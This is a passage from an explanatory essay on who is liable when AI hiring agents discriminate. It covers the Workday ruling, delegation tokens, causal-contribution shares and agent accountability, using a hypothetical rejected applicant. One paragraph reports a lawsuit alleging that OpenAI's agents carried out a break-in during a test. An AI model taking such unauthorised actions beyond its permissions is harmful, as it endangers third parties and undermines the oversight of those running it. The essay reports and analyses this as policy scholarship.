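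The comparison with professionals is also imperfect. A client can ask a lawyer to explain the advice they gave, and then give the lawyer better instructions. An employer that can't tell why a tool rejects people may have the right to correct it but not know what to correct. AI agents may fit the legal test better because the accounting firm can tell its agent mid-run to ignore commuting, though the firm still has to find out that commuting is the problem.

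The 2024 ruling doesn't settle the matter. Lin focused on what employers had delegated. She noted that, according to the complaint, customers did not tightly control the tools, and she treated this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. An appeal court might want more evidence of control. Workday also relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the federal appeal court for the western states held that individual supervisors aren't liable as agents. Lin replied that that court wanted to protect individuals with few resources, a concern that doesn't apply to a large company.

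Chang points out that California adopted a similar definition of an agent in October 2025, and that the applicants' latest complaint uses it. He calls these and Lin's ruling three independent sources that agree. But California's definition and the complaint both came after her ruling, and the applicants benefit from the definition, so the two are weak evidence that a higher court would agree with Lin.

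Vendors also object that this liability would cripple their industry. Chang answers that recruiters and staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and that contracts can divide the cost. Dividing the cost by contract works better for large customers than for small ones. If the accounting firm has to accept the vendor's standard contract, it may end up promising to cover the vendor's losses.

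### Which suppliers the ruling would reach

If the accounting firm buys an agent made for recruiting, the agent's vendor closely resembles Workday. The software decides who hears about a job and who gets an interview, so the vendor would probably be a legal agent under Lin's reasoning. The mapping tool's supplier is more like the spreadsheet company, because its tool calculates a journey time and the recruiting software decides what to do with it. The firm would remain liable in either case.

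A vendor of recruiting agents might also count as an employment agency. That theory failed against Workday, but a recruiting agent searches for people and writes to them, which comes much closer to finding workers. Employment agencies may not refuse to refer people on discriminatory grounds, but Lin left open whether they can be liable for disparate impact. That would matter for Grace because nobody meant to exclude her.

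A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. If the recruiter types "find us an accountant", she hands over much of the decision, but the developer may never have agreed to recruit for anyone. Chang thinks the publisher of an openly available model isn't an agent of a firm that runs the model itself, because the firm has delegated nothing to the publisher. Title VII covers employers with at least 15 employees and their agents, so if the accounting firm has 12, neither it nor its vendor would be covered on this theory.

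### Proof of authority

To divide responsibility for an agent's act, an investigator needs to know who authorised it, what limits they set, and which component did what. A login record often doesn't show even who authorised the act, because when an agent uses a recruiter's password, its actions are recorded as the recruiter's.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which let the other party in an interaction know that it is dealing with an AI agent and can include information about that agent. The paper also recommends activity logs and real-time monitoring.

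South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add proof of what the agent may do. Their design extends the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. For the recruiting agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The recruiter logs in, and the login service issues a token that confirms who she is.
2. A second token identifies the agent and describes its properties.
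3. The recruiter signs a delegation token that links the two and sets limits, such as "may search profiles and book up to eight interviews until Friday, may not discuss salary".
4. The job site or calendar checks the tokens before it lets the agent act.

If the agent then tries to book a ninth interview, the calendar can reject the booking, and the log will show that the recruiter hadn't authorised it. People usually state such limits in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into rules that a computer can check.

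These tokens would not have helped Grace. The agent had permission to search and to write to people, and it stayed within those permissions when it skipped her. Checking an agent's authority can show when it exceeds its permissions, but not when it unfairly leaves someone out.

### Calculating each party's share

Hu and colleagues want records that also link each component to the harm and to the party behind it, which they call explicit provenance. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

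κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ].

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the trajectory, and τ₋ₚ is the same trajectory with the party's relevant choices removed or made neutral. A party's responsibility is proportional to this contribution, but only if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. A party can't escape responsibility by failing to test its product, because it is judged on what it should have known. If the parties' shares don't add up to full responsibility, the rest goes to institutions that could have prevented the harm, such as standards bodies or regulators.

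The table applies this to Grace with invented figures. As things were, the agent had a 90% chance of skipping her. The shares assume that institutions bear none of the responsibility.

| Party and changed choice | Chance of skipping Grace | Contribution | Share if all could foresee the harm | Share if the tool supplier could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm: no instruction about who will stay | 30% | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
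| Tool supplier: correct journey times | 40% | 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Developer: complaints affect only the person who made them | 50% | 0.4 | 27% | 40% |

How a third of the responsibility is assigned depends on a judgement about what the tool supplier could foresee, which cannot be settled from a log. The formula also works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the wrong journey time or the saved complaints alone would have led the agent to skip Grace, correcting only one would leave the chance of skipping her at 90%. Both contributions would then be zero, even though together they explain why the agent skipped her.

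Hu and colleagues don't claim to measure these contributions directly. In early experiments, they trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail. On web tasks, for example, a search that didn't fit the task, about a quarter of the way through a run, indicated a 51% risk of failure. They attribute that search to the developer of the search skill, for not setting limits. When an agent detours to an outside search engine, they attribute that to the platform's operator. But a warning sign isn't necessarily a cause, since an agent may leave a site because the run is already going wrong. The experiments therefore support stopping a run early more than they support blaming anyone for its failure.

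For deployment, Hu and colleagues would also require developers to test every combination of components that might run together. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs but more than a million possible combinations, so in practice someone would have to choose which ones to test. They accept that such requirements cost money and may favour large companies, but argue that a lack of trust is holding agents back more than the cost of keeping records would.

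The records also create a privacy problem. To prove that the agent skipped Grace because of her journey, the firm has to keep information about where she lives, even though she never applied. Jenkins and colleagues suggest storing logs in layers, so that an auditor can open the details of one incident without seeing everything else. They also suggest deleting routine data sooner than evidence.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, also relies on foreseeability. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that a break-in by OpenAI's agents during a test was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that theory. OpenAI was running its own agents, so even a ruling against it might not settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer.

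### What developers disclose

A firm can foresee an agent's mistakes only if it knows something about how the agent was tested. Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for this information on 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

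The index records what developers publish, so a gap doesn't prove that a developer did no testing, but it does make it hard for the accounting firm to choose a careful supplier. A developer that publishes little also weakens its defence, since it can hardly argue that its customers should have foreseen a problem that only its tests could reveal.

### Agents that answer to each other

All of this concerns the accountability of people and organisations. Cranefield and Oren ask instead what would be needed for AI agents to give accounts of themselves and demand them from other agents or people. They see the main benefit as learning, because an account can reveal a bad rule before that rule does more damage.

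In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake. A human operator questions it and learns that it went around a rescue robot and met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The robot hadn't asked for a new map because its rules allowed this only if the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator changes the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several drones fail, and the operator's supervisor holds the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

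Something similar could happen in recruiting. If Grace had an agent that noticed the job, it could ask the firm's agent why it hadn't contacted her. The firm's agent might answer that her journey took 80 minutes, and Grace's agent could reply that the new train takes 35. The firm's agent could then write to her and report the faulty map. This exchange might take seconds, whereas Mobley's lawsuit is almost four years old.

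Before agents can do this reliably, they need to know what to record before anyone asks, how much to tell, and when a complaint is worth the trouble. Cranefield and Oren point out that an outcome can be acceptable without being the best possible. If a taxi driver says a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes, the passenger can't reasonably complain that it took 25. A candidate's agent that demanded an account of every small delay would waste time. They also warn that each inquiry may add another rule, which could eventually leave agents with as much bureaucracy as universities have.

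They expect possible sanctions to motivate a rational agent, which conflicts with Kolt's point that punishment doesn't deter a program. An agent built on a language model may not plan around a future penalty unless its developer trained it to. But an account can still lead to a correction without any threat, as with the robot's rule about maps.

The agent's account could help Grace establish what happened, but a person or company would still have to compensate her for the lost job. The firm and its suppliers might also dispute the account, especially if one of them controls the agent that gave it.
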